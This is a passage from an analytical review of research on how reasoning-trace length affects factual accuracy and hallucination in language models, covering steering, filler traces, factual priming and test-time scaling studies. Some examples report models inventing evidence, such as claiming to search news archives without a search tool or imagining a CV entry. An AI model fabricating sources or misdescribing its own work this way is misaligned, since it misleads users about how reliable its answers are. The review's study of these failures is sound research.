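Liu and colleagues also changed the length of traces by steering, which requires neither a limit nor an added word. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers sorted a model's responses to a set of questions into long and short traces by counting tokens. They averaged the hidden states over the reasoning tokens in each group and subtracted one average from the other. For layer $\ell$ this gives

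$$d^{\ell} = \mathcal{S}^{\ell}_{\text{long}} - \mathcal{S}^{\ell}_{\text{short}}$$

which is a direction from "short" towards "long". While the model writes a new response, they add a small multiple of this direction to its hidden states:

$$\mathcal{S}^{\ell}_{\text{steered}} = \mathcal{S}^{\ell} + \alpha\, d^{\ell}$$

They varied $\alpha$ between −0.15 and 0.15. A higher value makes the model write a longer trace.

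This method lets the model finish its reasoning without interruption, but $d^{\ell}$ contains everything that differs on average between the long and short traces. If the long traces came mainly from hard questions, the direction may also represent difficulty or hesitation, and adding it could make the model less certain as well as more verbose. Difficulty would then confound the experiment even though the researchers control $\alpha$. The rise and subsequent fall in accuracy that Liu and colleagues found could therefore be partly due to changes other than length. Calculating the direction from long and short traces for the same questions would reduce this problem. They also took the traces from the benchmark they were testing on, so the direction may suit those questions better than others.

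Filler traces come closest to changing length alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace, and had the model answer again. Comparing this with a single "Let me think." changes the amount of text while keeping the mode and content the same. The longer filler helped somewhat, but less than real reasoning did.

Filling the reasoning trace with meaningless tokens is a clean test of whether extra length alone helps a model. It can't show what happens when a user asks for more effort, because the model then adds facts, guesses and checks. Models have also probably seen few filler traces in training, so a very long one might do harm simply because it is unusual.

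### Why the best length varies

For tasks that require several steps, accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) calls this an inverted U. To vary length, the study gave each model eight worked examples at one of three levels of complexity and sampled 20 solutions at each level. It did not request a certain number of tokens, because models follow such requests poorly and may add padding. It also avoided cut-offs, which would have made long solutions look worse. The study counted the steps in each solution, because a trace can have more steps and still use fewer tokens per step.

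On hard competition problems, accuracy peaked at about 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 4 for one with 72 billion. For the larger model, the longest solutions were up to 40 points less accurate than those of the best length. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, since Wu and colleagues chose the best length from the same accuracies, with only 30 questions per model. Long solutions may also include attempts that went wrong early.

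Their experiment with small models trained only on addition avoids the second problem. A control token set how many additions went into each step, so the model could solve the same problem in many easy steps or a few hard ones. The researchers therefore controlled the length and knew exactly what the added steps contained. For problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

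They explain the pattern by a trade-off. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also creates more opportunities for error. For instance, three steps that are each 90% reliable give a right answer 73% of the time. Six steps at 97% give 83%, but thirty steps at 99% give only 74%. In their simplest model, accuracy with $N$ steps is

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^{N}$$

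where $T$ is the number of operations in the problem, $M$ is how many operations the model can manage in one step, $C$ is the greatest difficulty its training covers, and $\alpha$ is a constant (unrelated to the one used in steering). The term $T/(NM)$ is the chance of getting a step's answer wrong, which shrinks as the steps get smaller. The term $T/C$ is the chance of picking out the wrong sub-problem. It stays the same however small the steps are, so a long enough chain always loses accuracy. A harder problem (larger $T$) has a longer best length, and a more capable model (larger $M$) has a shorter one.

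*Critical Thinking* (2025) also found that performance peaks at a certain length across a range of logic and state-tracking tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also concludes that the best length falls as models become more capable, but it found no single best length for a set of competition problems that varied in difficulty. Average performance over such a set may peak at a length that suits few of its problems.

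It is less clear that this applies to hallucination. A question about who won a prize in 2010 has no obvious steps to divide up, so the formula gives no reason to expect a best length for it. The theory also does not separately model the correction of earlier mistakes, which is common in long traces.

### What the added tokens contain

A more basic difficulty is that the effect of a longer trace is undefined until we specify what the extra tokens contain. Suppose a model has written 500 tokens about where a minor politician was born and is leaning towards one town. In the next 500 tokens, it might check that town against other things it knows, recall facts about the politician's family, repeat its case for the town, or guess at other towns. Checking or recalling might lead it to the right town, while repeating or guessing might leave it more confident of a wrong one, even though the trace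 would be 1,000 tokens long in every case.

Some direct evidence suggests that traces of the same length differ between right and wrong answers. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the two while adjusting for length, the model and the question. On one set of puzzles, traces for wrong answers had about 0.4 more hedging words per 1,000 characters. On another task, there was no clear difference in hedging, but traces for wrong answers had more repetition. These are correlations, so hedging and repetition may accompany errors without causing them.

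The content of reasoning also tends to change as traces get longer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that generating hypotheses takes up more of the reasoning in longer traces and on harder problems. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly models' hidden states moved while they worked on competitive programming problems. Before adjustment for length, this directness fell with difficulty in both reasoning and ordinary models. After adjustment, it rose with difficulty in the reasoning models (a median correlation of 0.41) and was nearly unrelated to difficulty in the ordinary ones (−0.04).

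The best evidence on the other side comes from *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which asked models to reason in many styles, including bullet points, numbers only, text without spaces, and Chinese. On mathematics questions, accuracy depended mainly on the length of the reasoning and hardly at all on the style. However, most of these instructions change how a model writes its reasoning more than what it works out, and the paper limits its claim to reasonably informative traces. Length can be a fair measure of useful reasoning as long as the added tokens continue the same kind of reasoning, but not once a model starts to repeat itself or invent evidence.

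An experiment can give a definite answer to the narrower question of how a particular model's errors change when its effort is raised from low to high on a particular set of questions. The result is an average over whatever the model does with the extra tokens, which is enough to choose a setting for that model on similar questions. But it may not carry over to another model, which may use its extra tokens differently, and it doesn't show whether using the same number of tokens in another way would have prevented the errors.

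## Factual questions: what reasoning adds to recall

Reasoning helps models answer even simple factual questions that have no steps to work through, such as who wrote a particular novel. To investigate why, Gekhman and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions.

The first set was SimpleQA Verified. The second came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from templates, and had 250 questions on each of four subjects: the author of a work, a person's spouse, the company that makes a product, and a musician's label. Each of these questions has one clear correct answer and too many possible answers for guessing to work well. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

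Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. This suggests that reasoning helped the models produce some correct answers they would hardly ever have produced otherwise. If it had only made fairly probable answers more probable, the models without reasoning would have caught up after enough attempts.

Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B most on SimpleQA Verified, nearly doubling pass@k at some values of k. Part of that gain could come from the sampling settings. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B chose each token from the most probable candidates that together made up 80% of the probability, compared with 95% with reasoning on. A correct name that starts with an improbable token might therefore never appear with reasoning off, even in 100 attempts. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the same settings in both modes, so its results don't have this problem.

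Reasoning also helps when the model gives only one answer. With reasoning, the share of questions Gemini-2.5-Flash answered correctly rose from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions. These figures exclude 25 SimpleQA Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions questions, and they don't show how many of the additional correct answers replaced wrong answers rather than abstentions.

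To summarise each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues define a measure of reasoning effectiveness:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050}\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on, $q_k$ is pass@k with reasoning off, and 5,050 is the sum of the weights from 1 to 100. $\Omega$ is the relative improvement in pass@k, averaged with more weight on larger $k$. Values of $k$ above 50 get about 75% of the weight and pass@1 gets 0.02%, so $\Omega$ reflects almost nothing about single answers. It was higher for less capable models, partly because the same absolute gain is a larger relative improvement when the starting score is low. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% improvement, while a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

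Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on complex questions than on simple ones, as it should if it works by breaking complicated questions into parts. They compared the gain on questions in SimpleQA Verified labelled as needing reasoning or several steps with the gain on the rest. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. With 903 of the 1,000 questions labelled single-hop, there were too few complex ones to rule out a moderate difference. But most of the gain must have come from simple questions, since the dataset contains few others.

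### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

If a model can answer a simple question only after reasoning, it presumably already had the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests this more directly by measuring separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. The study covers 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with more than 4 million graded responses.

One of the facts tested is that three former members of another band formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To see whether a model has stored this, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name. With reasoning off, the model makes eight attempts to continue the sentence and eight to answer a question about it. The researchers count the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct.

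They then test recall without the article by asking the model to name the band's bassist in two questions and the bassist's band in two others. They count the fact as known only if the model answers all four correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% even with it. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that it had not stored. This difference is good evidence that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts rather than deduce or guess them, as the questions involve no chain of inference.

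However, the size of the recall problem depends on how storage and recall are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question independently, it would count as recalling only 66% of the facts. The article's opening may also help a model guess the missing name, although the researchers excluded names that seemed easy to guess.

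The 11–12% figure is also a best case, because a fact that a model knows without reasoning counts as directly recalled even if the model gets it wrong with reasoning on. A user who always leaves reasoning on might therefore see more failures. Such losses were probably uncommon, because reasoning generally raised the share of correct answers that a model gave to the same question.

Greater variety in a model's answers would not explain that consistency. Reasoning could raise pass@100 by making the answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck, but a fact counts as known here only if most of the answers are right.

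*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular facts, but rare facts also had much more room for improvement. Of the stored facts that the model had failed to recall without reasoning, reasoning recovered about 55% of the rare ones and 73% of the popular ones, so by this measure it worked better on popular facts.

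The direction of the question also mattered. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts when asked in the order of the article and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced this gap from nine points to two. The models had no such difficulty when they could choose from four answers, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions. This suggests that the models had learned the connection in both directions but had trouble producing the name.

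In these tests, reasoning probably reduced hallucination as well as raising accuracy. Fewer than 5% of responses were partly right, unverifiable or not attempted, so when reasoning recovered a fact, it almost always replaced a wrong answer with a right one. That may not be true where models often decline to answer, since *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* attributes most changes in hallucination to willingness to answer. The experiment also did not test how the length of reasoning affects hallucination, because each model reasoned either at its default setting or not at all.

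### Replacing the trace with filler

A longer trace gives a model more computation as well as more text. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much processing it can do before it begins its answer. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, it performs 500 more rounds of processing and can attend to the results when it answers. This could help even if the 500 tokens meant nothing. Gekhman and colleagues call this possibility a computational buffer. They tested it on Gemini-2.5-Flash with filler traces that repeated "Let me think." to the length of the original trace. As a control, they used the phrase once.

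Compared with reasoning off, the long filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real reasoning, tested on slightly fewer questions, reached 27.9% and 56.9%. Filler therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and more than four fifths on EntityQuestions, even though it had no content.

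Part of that gain may have come from switching the mode. But within the same mode, long filler gave a consistently higher pass@k than the single phrase, so the additional length must have helped. This comparison comes closest to testing length alone, because only the number of repetitions differs.

In one example, the model had to give the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. Its trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web, which the model couldn't do. Long filler also led to 2018, while the single phrase led to a wrong answer. One case proves little, especially when the wrong answer is only a year off, but it shows how a trace could help without containing any relevant facts.

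Gekhman and colleagues also tested filler of several fixed lengths. On SimpleQA Verified, $\Omega$ rose, with small fluctuations, as the input grew to 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

The best length for real reasoning may not be 2,048 tokens. That figure comes from one model, and because $\Omega$ gives so little weight to pass@1, accuracy on single answers might peak at a different length. The decline may also reflect how unusual very long filler is, whereas a real trace of 8,192 tokens would be closer to the model's training data.

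According to Gekhman and colleagues, early studies of chain of thought found no benefit from filler, but later ones found a benefit after models had been trained to use it. Reasoning training may teach models to use filler as a by-product. That would fit the view in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that reasoning for recall is any text that helps the model retrieve a fact, even if it makes no sense to a human reader.

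### Recalling related facts first

Filler never fully matched real reasoning at any length, so the content of the trace must also contribute. When Gekhman and colleagues read the traces, they found few logical derivations. The model mostly listed candidate answers, described searches it would run, and recalled facts related to the question. They suspected that recalling these facts helped the model answer correctly, an effect they call factual priming.

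To test this, they had to separate the facts from everything else in a trace, above all from the answer. If a list still said who wrote the novel, the model would only need to copy it. They cleaned each list in three stages, using Gemini models:

- Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted complete statements of fact and left out plans, guesses about the question and isolated names.
- Gemini-2.5-Flash removed facts that only repeated information from the question.
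- Gemini-2.5-Pro removed statements that linked the answer to the question. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, since the two could differ.

A name could stay on the list if it appeared in another context. For example, the list could include the novelist's birthplace but not the fact that she wrote the novel in question.

The researchers gave Gemini-2.5-Flash these lists of facts either in place of the reasoning trace or in the prompt with reasoning turned off. In both cases, the lists gave much better results than meaningless text of about the same length, and a short list recovered most of what full reasoning had added to pass@k. On EntityQuestions, a list in place of the trace did as well as the whole trace and used far fewer tokens.

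One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the text with reasoning off, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

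This case also shows why it is hard to separate priming from inference. A list of nine kings rules out nine wrong answers and shows which dynasty the tenth belonged to. More generally, a model may settle on an answer early and then recall facts that fit it. Those facts could point towards the answer even with its name removed. The researchers tried a stricter version that removed every fact mentioning the answer. It did worse than the main version but much better than meaningless text, so direct mentions can't explain the whole effect, though indirect hints might still explain some of it.

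The result bears on length because a short list of facts can do as well as a long trace. If the benefit comes mostly from a few relevant facts, more tokens should help when they add another relevant fact and do little when they repeat the question or describe a search. Filler also helps by itself, but only up to a point.

### When the recalled facts are false

The model produces these facts from memory, so some of them will be false. To find out how much that matters, Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 traces for each question. A separate call to Gemini-2.5-Flash used web search to verify each fact. They discarded traces that had no facts and traces with at least one fact that the checker couldn't classify. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

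| | Clean traces: correct answers | Hallucinated traces: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The gap is large, but hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. For each question, they plotted the accuracy of clean traces on the horizontal axis and that of hallucinated traces on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

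If the fitted line passes through the origin, a slope of 0.84 means that hallucinated traces are correct 84% as often as clean ones on the same question, for example 42% of the time instead of 50%. The pooled gap in the table is much larger, with hallucinated traces correct only 64% as often as clean ones on SimpleQA Verified and 45% as often on EntityQuestions. Much of that gap therefore probably reflects differences in question difficulty. Some of the remaining difference could be noise, because random error in the accuracy of clean traces also flattens a fitted line, and some points may be based on as few as ten clean traces. The average difference within questions would be a more direct measure.

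The checking has weaknesses too. The researchers reviewed 20 of the checker's verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. They also instructed the checker to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so true but obscure facts could have counted as hallucinations. Such facts are likely to appear in traces about obscure subjects, where the answers are also more often wrong. Comparing traces within a question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

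The audit did not measure trace length, but length affects how it classifies traces. If each fact has a 5% chance of being false, a trace with five facts has no false ones 77% of the time, and a trace with 20 facts only 36%. Longer traces that recall more facts will therefore more often contain a false one, even if the model is equally reliable throughout. Whether they give worse answers depends on whether the additional false facts hurt more than the additional true ones help. The audit can't show this because it puts a trace with one false fact in 20 in the same category as a trace with one in two.

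The false facts also may not have caused the wrong answers. An earlier error in the trace may produce both. An experiment could test this by changing one true fact in a clean trace to a false one and having the model answer again.

Even without a causal explanation, false facts can help to decide which traces to trust. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that keeps only certain traces out of the 100 for each question:

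| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that recall only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

These gains are about three points in accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, most of the gain came from keeping traces that recalled any facts, which requires no fact-checking. The strictest rule requires a web search for every fact, and someone with web search would usually do better to look up the answer directly. The researchers suggest using the idea in training instead, by rewarding traces that recall correct facts. They did not find trace length useful for choosing between traces, because longer ones weren't consistently better and the best length is unknown.

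### Larger token budgets and training on longer traces

The studies above show that reasoning can help recall, but only the filler experiment varies the length of the reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* reports a 2–8% gain in accuracy from more computation, based on 168 experimental runs and about 1.7 million traces. Most of its questions, such as who was president in 2012 of the country that uses a certain currency, require combining several facts, so the results are less direct evidence about the recall of single facts.

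The researchers collected traces from two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on about 3,500 questions. They then collected a second set in which the models were given paths from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things (for example, Seychelles – continent – Africa). They fine-tuned six ordinary Qwen2.5 models separately on each set and tested them on six datasets. The fine-tuning changes three things that could each affect accuracy: the models imitate stronger ones, some of the traces contain facts from the graph, and the models learn to reason at greater length.

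The knowledge-graph traces were shorter, averaging 929 tokens compared with 1,399, and more accurate, with 65% correct answers compared with 49%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the graph paths in the prompt sometimes contained the answer. For example, one question asked where in the world Seychelles is, and the paths stated that it is in Africa.

For four of the six sizes, the unweighted averages of the paper's scores over the six test sets are:

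| Qwen2.5 model | Direct answer | Asked to think step by step | Trained on plain traces | Trained on graph traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 18.2% | 15.9% | 24.1% | 25.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 30.6% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 35.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.8% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 33.6% |
| 32 billion | 49.8% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |

Distillation seems to account for most of the improvement in the two small models. Asking them to think step by step, without new training, made them less accurate. Training on plain traces added four to six points, and the graph added at most about one more. The 32-billion-parameter model hardly changed under any condition. Longer reasoning might also have helped these models, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because the same training taught them both to write long traces and what to put in them.

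In one experiment in the paper, the researchers varied length separately by using budget forcing on two fine-tuned versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. They tested limits from 256 to 8,192 tokens on 1,000 questions. Accuracy rose up to 2,048 tokens and then levelled off. The traces used in training averaged roughly 700 to 1,500 tokens, depending on the source, so limits of 256 or 512 would have interrupted many attempts. Accuracy therefore probably rose because higher limits let the model finish. Forcing the model to continue beyond 2,048 tokens, when most traces would have been complete, brought no clear gain.

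The researchers also added computation by drawing up to 16 answers to each question, which increases the number of traces but not their length. The chance that at least one answer was correct (pass@k) rose steadily with the number of answers, as it always does. When the researchers instead took a majority vote, accuracy peaked at two answers and then declined. It peaked there because they scored ties as correct, and two different answers always tie. At $k = 2$, the vote therefore succeeds whenever either answer is right, which makes it the same as pass@2.

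Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas later revised the paper and renamed it *Follow the Path* (2026). The new abstract no longer mentions the 2–8% gain from token budgets. It emphasises training on traces grounded in the knowledge graph, which raised pass@k, where the model can make several attempts, by 6–14 points and helped most on questions that need three or more links between facts.

The revised text of *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* adds results on SimpleQA, which come closer to testing recall alone. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 8.7% of questions correctly without a request to reason and 9.9% when asked to think step by step. It scored 9.4% after training on plain traces and 7.8% after training on graph traces. For a model of this size, training on long traces from stronger models did not improve recall of stored facts any more than simply asking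 the model to reason.

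## Factual questions: when further reasoning adds wrong answers

Switching reasoning on helps a model recall facts. Making it reason for longer mostly doesn't, and it often produces more wrong answers. The main evidence is *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, by Zhao, Hooi and Ng of the National University of Singapore. Test-time scaling means spending more computation on a question while answering it, as opposed to training the model for longer. The researchers gave 14 reasoning models 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES, without search. They lengthened the reasoning in whichever way each model allowed:

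| Method | Models | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b | Low, medium, high |
| Effort setting | Grok-3 mini | Low, high |
| Thinking budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256 to 2,048 tokens |
| Thinking budget | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024 to 4,096 tokens |
| Appending "Wait" | Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | 0 to 12 times |

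Accuracy barely changed in most models. o4-mini was about as accurate at high effort as at low, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b (a small OpenAI model that anyone can download) gained three to five points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although the length of their traces more than doubled again. Only the two Gemini models improved steadily, and their smallest budgets had often cut the reasoning short.

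The paper's summary may be slightly too pessimistic about accuracy. The paper counts a model as improving only if accuracy rises by more than two points at every step, so GPT-5's early gain on FRAMES doesn't qualify. A two-point change on SimpleQA is only 16 questions, about as much as chance could produce. The study could easily have missed a small gain, but not a large one.

Hallucination rates moved much more:

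| Model | Change in hallucination rate on SimpleQA, shortest to longest reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | over +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | over +5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | over −12 points |

GPT-5 mini's reasoning traces grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and those of GPT-5, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b became more than eight times as long. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved most, and its traces grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. Even with the longer traces, it gave more wrong answers than two smaller models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B.

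GPT-5 mini's figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its prompt lacked the instruction to answer only when sure. The researchers also ran some of the models on SimpleQA Verified, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash again gave more wrong answers as they reasoned longer.

### Where the new errors came from

Zhao, Hooi and Ng compared each model's answers to the same question at two reasoning settings and identified the questions where an error appeared or disappeared. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions that the model had declined at low effort. On the other two tests, the figure was over 85%. Most errors that disappeared became abstentions. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA at high effort, it said "I don't know" in 93.1% of cases and found the right answer in the rest. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the share of abstentions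 was 88.8%.

So the models that got worse and those that improved differed mainly in whether more reasoning made them more likely to answer, and neither group recalled many more facts.

The 95.0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that longer reasoning doesn't turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model at low effort gets 5% of the questions right, gets 35% wrong and declines 60%. New errors can come only from the 65% it didn't get wrong, and 92% of those are questions it declined. If longer reasoning turned right answers and abstentions into errors at the same rate, 92% of the new errors would still come from abstentions, because the model had so few right answers at low effort.

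Some questions will also flip by chance, because gpt-oss-20b generates its words partly at random. It might decline a question once and answer it wrongly the next time at the same effort. Two runs at the same setting would have shown how often this happens. But chance flips go in both directions, so they can't explain a net rise of 25 points.

Another experiment in the paper dropped the instruction to answer only when sure. The models then attempted far more questions, and wrong answers rose above 90% for Qwen3-8B and above 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With so few abstentions left, longer reasoning could lower the hallucination rate substantially only by turning wrong answers into right ones. It did not consistently lower the rate for any of the models, and accuracy stayed nearly the same for GPT-5 and o3-mini. This experiment gives better evidence than the main one that the added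 tokens do little for recall, because changes in how often the models abstain can't hide much of an effect on recall.

### Spending the tokens on separate attempts

Hallucination rates fell when the researchers divided the same amount of computation among several short traces. They sampled up to 15 answers to each question and took the most common one. GPT-5 mini's rate fell by 8 points with 15 samples, but rose by over 15 points when a single trace became about eleven times as long. The rate also fell for the other four models in this experiment, by more than 15 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

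Most of these avoided errors also became abstentions. Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined to answer 73.9% and got 26.1% right. Qwen3-8B declined 96.7% and got 3.3% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on FACTS Parametric, where two thirds of the errors it avoided became right answers.

Voting probably works because wrong guesses tend to disagree. If six of 15 attempts end in "I don't know" and the other nine are spread over five different years, "I don't know" wins. In a single long trace, one guess can win because the model returns to it. The total number of tokens therefore doesn't reliably predict how often a model will be wrong, even on the same questions.

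### Whether longer reasoning reinforces a wrong guess

Zhao, Hooi and Ng suggest that models show confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Their main example is a question about when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it tried several years and settled on 2005. It then claimed to recall an AAAI list with his name under that year, imagined an entry on his CV, and mentioned 2005 more than 20 times before giving it as the answer.

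The right answer was 1993, which never appeared as a candidate in the trace. Early on, the model generated the false claim that AAAI first named fellows in 2001. This ruled out 1993 before the search for support began, so comparing the remaining years more impartially would not have helped.

A question from FRAMES is better evidence of bias. The task is to name the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before that one. The correct answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2*. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrongly dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, picked a game from 2014 and invented a villain called "The Ark". Later in the trace it mentioned the correct dates, 2012 for *Borderlands 2* and 2022 for *Wonderlands*, but dismissed them and returned to The Ark.

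In a third case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006. With 256 tokens, it declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its reasoning described a search of news archives and reported that CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave $2 million. The model had no search tool, and the reference answer was $3,000.

These traces show that a model can invent evidence for a guess and then rely on it. They don't show how often this happens or whether it causes the wrong answers. To get at frequency, the researchers located each wrong final answer in gpt-oss-20b's traces and recorded where it first appeared:

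| Test | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 45.7% of the way through | 17.2% |
| FRAMES | 68.2% of the way through | 26.3% |

They interpret this as the model reaching its wrong answer earlier when it reasons for longer, then returning to it repeatedly. But the position is measured as a share of the trace's length, so it falls when a model writes more after first naming the answer. On SimpleQA, the high-effort traces were over eight times as long. If a typical trace grew from 250 to 2,000 tokens, the wrong answer would first appear after about 114 tokens at low effort and 344 at high effort, or three times as late. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages. The wrong answer would appear after fewer tokens at high effort only if the traces had grown by a factor of less than about 2.7.

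The finding that wrong answers recur more often in longer traces has the same problem, since a longer trace has more room for repetition. Recurrences per 1,000 tokens would be a fairer measure. It would also help to know where right answers first appear and how often they recur. If right answers follow the same pattern, the model may be settling on a candidate early and then checking it, which would be harmless or even useful when the candidate is right.

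An earlier abstract, on the ICLR conference site, states that extended reasoning induces confirmation bias, but the paper's current abstract reports only patterns consistent with it. A direct test would place a wrong candidate answer near the start of a reasoning trace and let the model continue for different lengths. If confirmation bias is the cause, training a model to consider alternatives should reduce the errors. If higher effort merely makes a model less likely to decline to answer, a stricter rule about when to answer might be enough.

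### What reasoning cannot add

Zhao, Hooi and Ng give a theoretical argument that longer reasoning has limited value for recall. They consider facts that nobody could infer from general knowledge, such as a stranger's birthday. For a question $c$, the right answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates. The trained model $\hat{p}$ generates text $T_k$ in $k$ rounds of sampling, and the final answer $\hat{R}$ depends only on the question and that text. Information about the right answer can therefore reach $\hat{R}$ only through the model.

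Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. A standard result called the data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; T_k \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

so the answer can't contain more information about the truth than the trained model does, however long the model reasons. Sampling many answers and voting doesn't escape the limit either.

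Fano's inequality, another standard result, turns this into a minimum error rate:

$$\text{error rate} \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

Here $I$ stands for $I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$, the information that the trained model holds about the right answer, and an abstention counts as an error. If the model never learned someone's birthday, $I$ is zero and $m$ is 365, so the error rate is at least $1 - 0.693/5.900$, or about 88%. The actual error rate is higher, since a random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The bound gets looser when the model has partial information. If it has learned the month but not the day, its best guess is still wrong about 97% of the time, but the bound is only 46%.

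A version that separates abstentions from wrong answers is more relevant to hallucination:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{answer rate} - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For unknown birthdays the last term is about 12%, so a model that attempts 30% of the questions must get at least 18% of all the questions wrong, and one that attempts 90% must get at least 78% wrong. If longer reasoning makes a model attempt more questions about things it never learned, nearly all the extra attempts will be wrong. The theorem doesn't predict that longer reasoning leads to more attempts. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, though Grok-3 mini attempted fewer questions when it reasoned longer.

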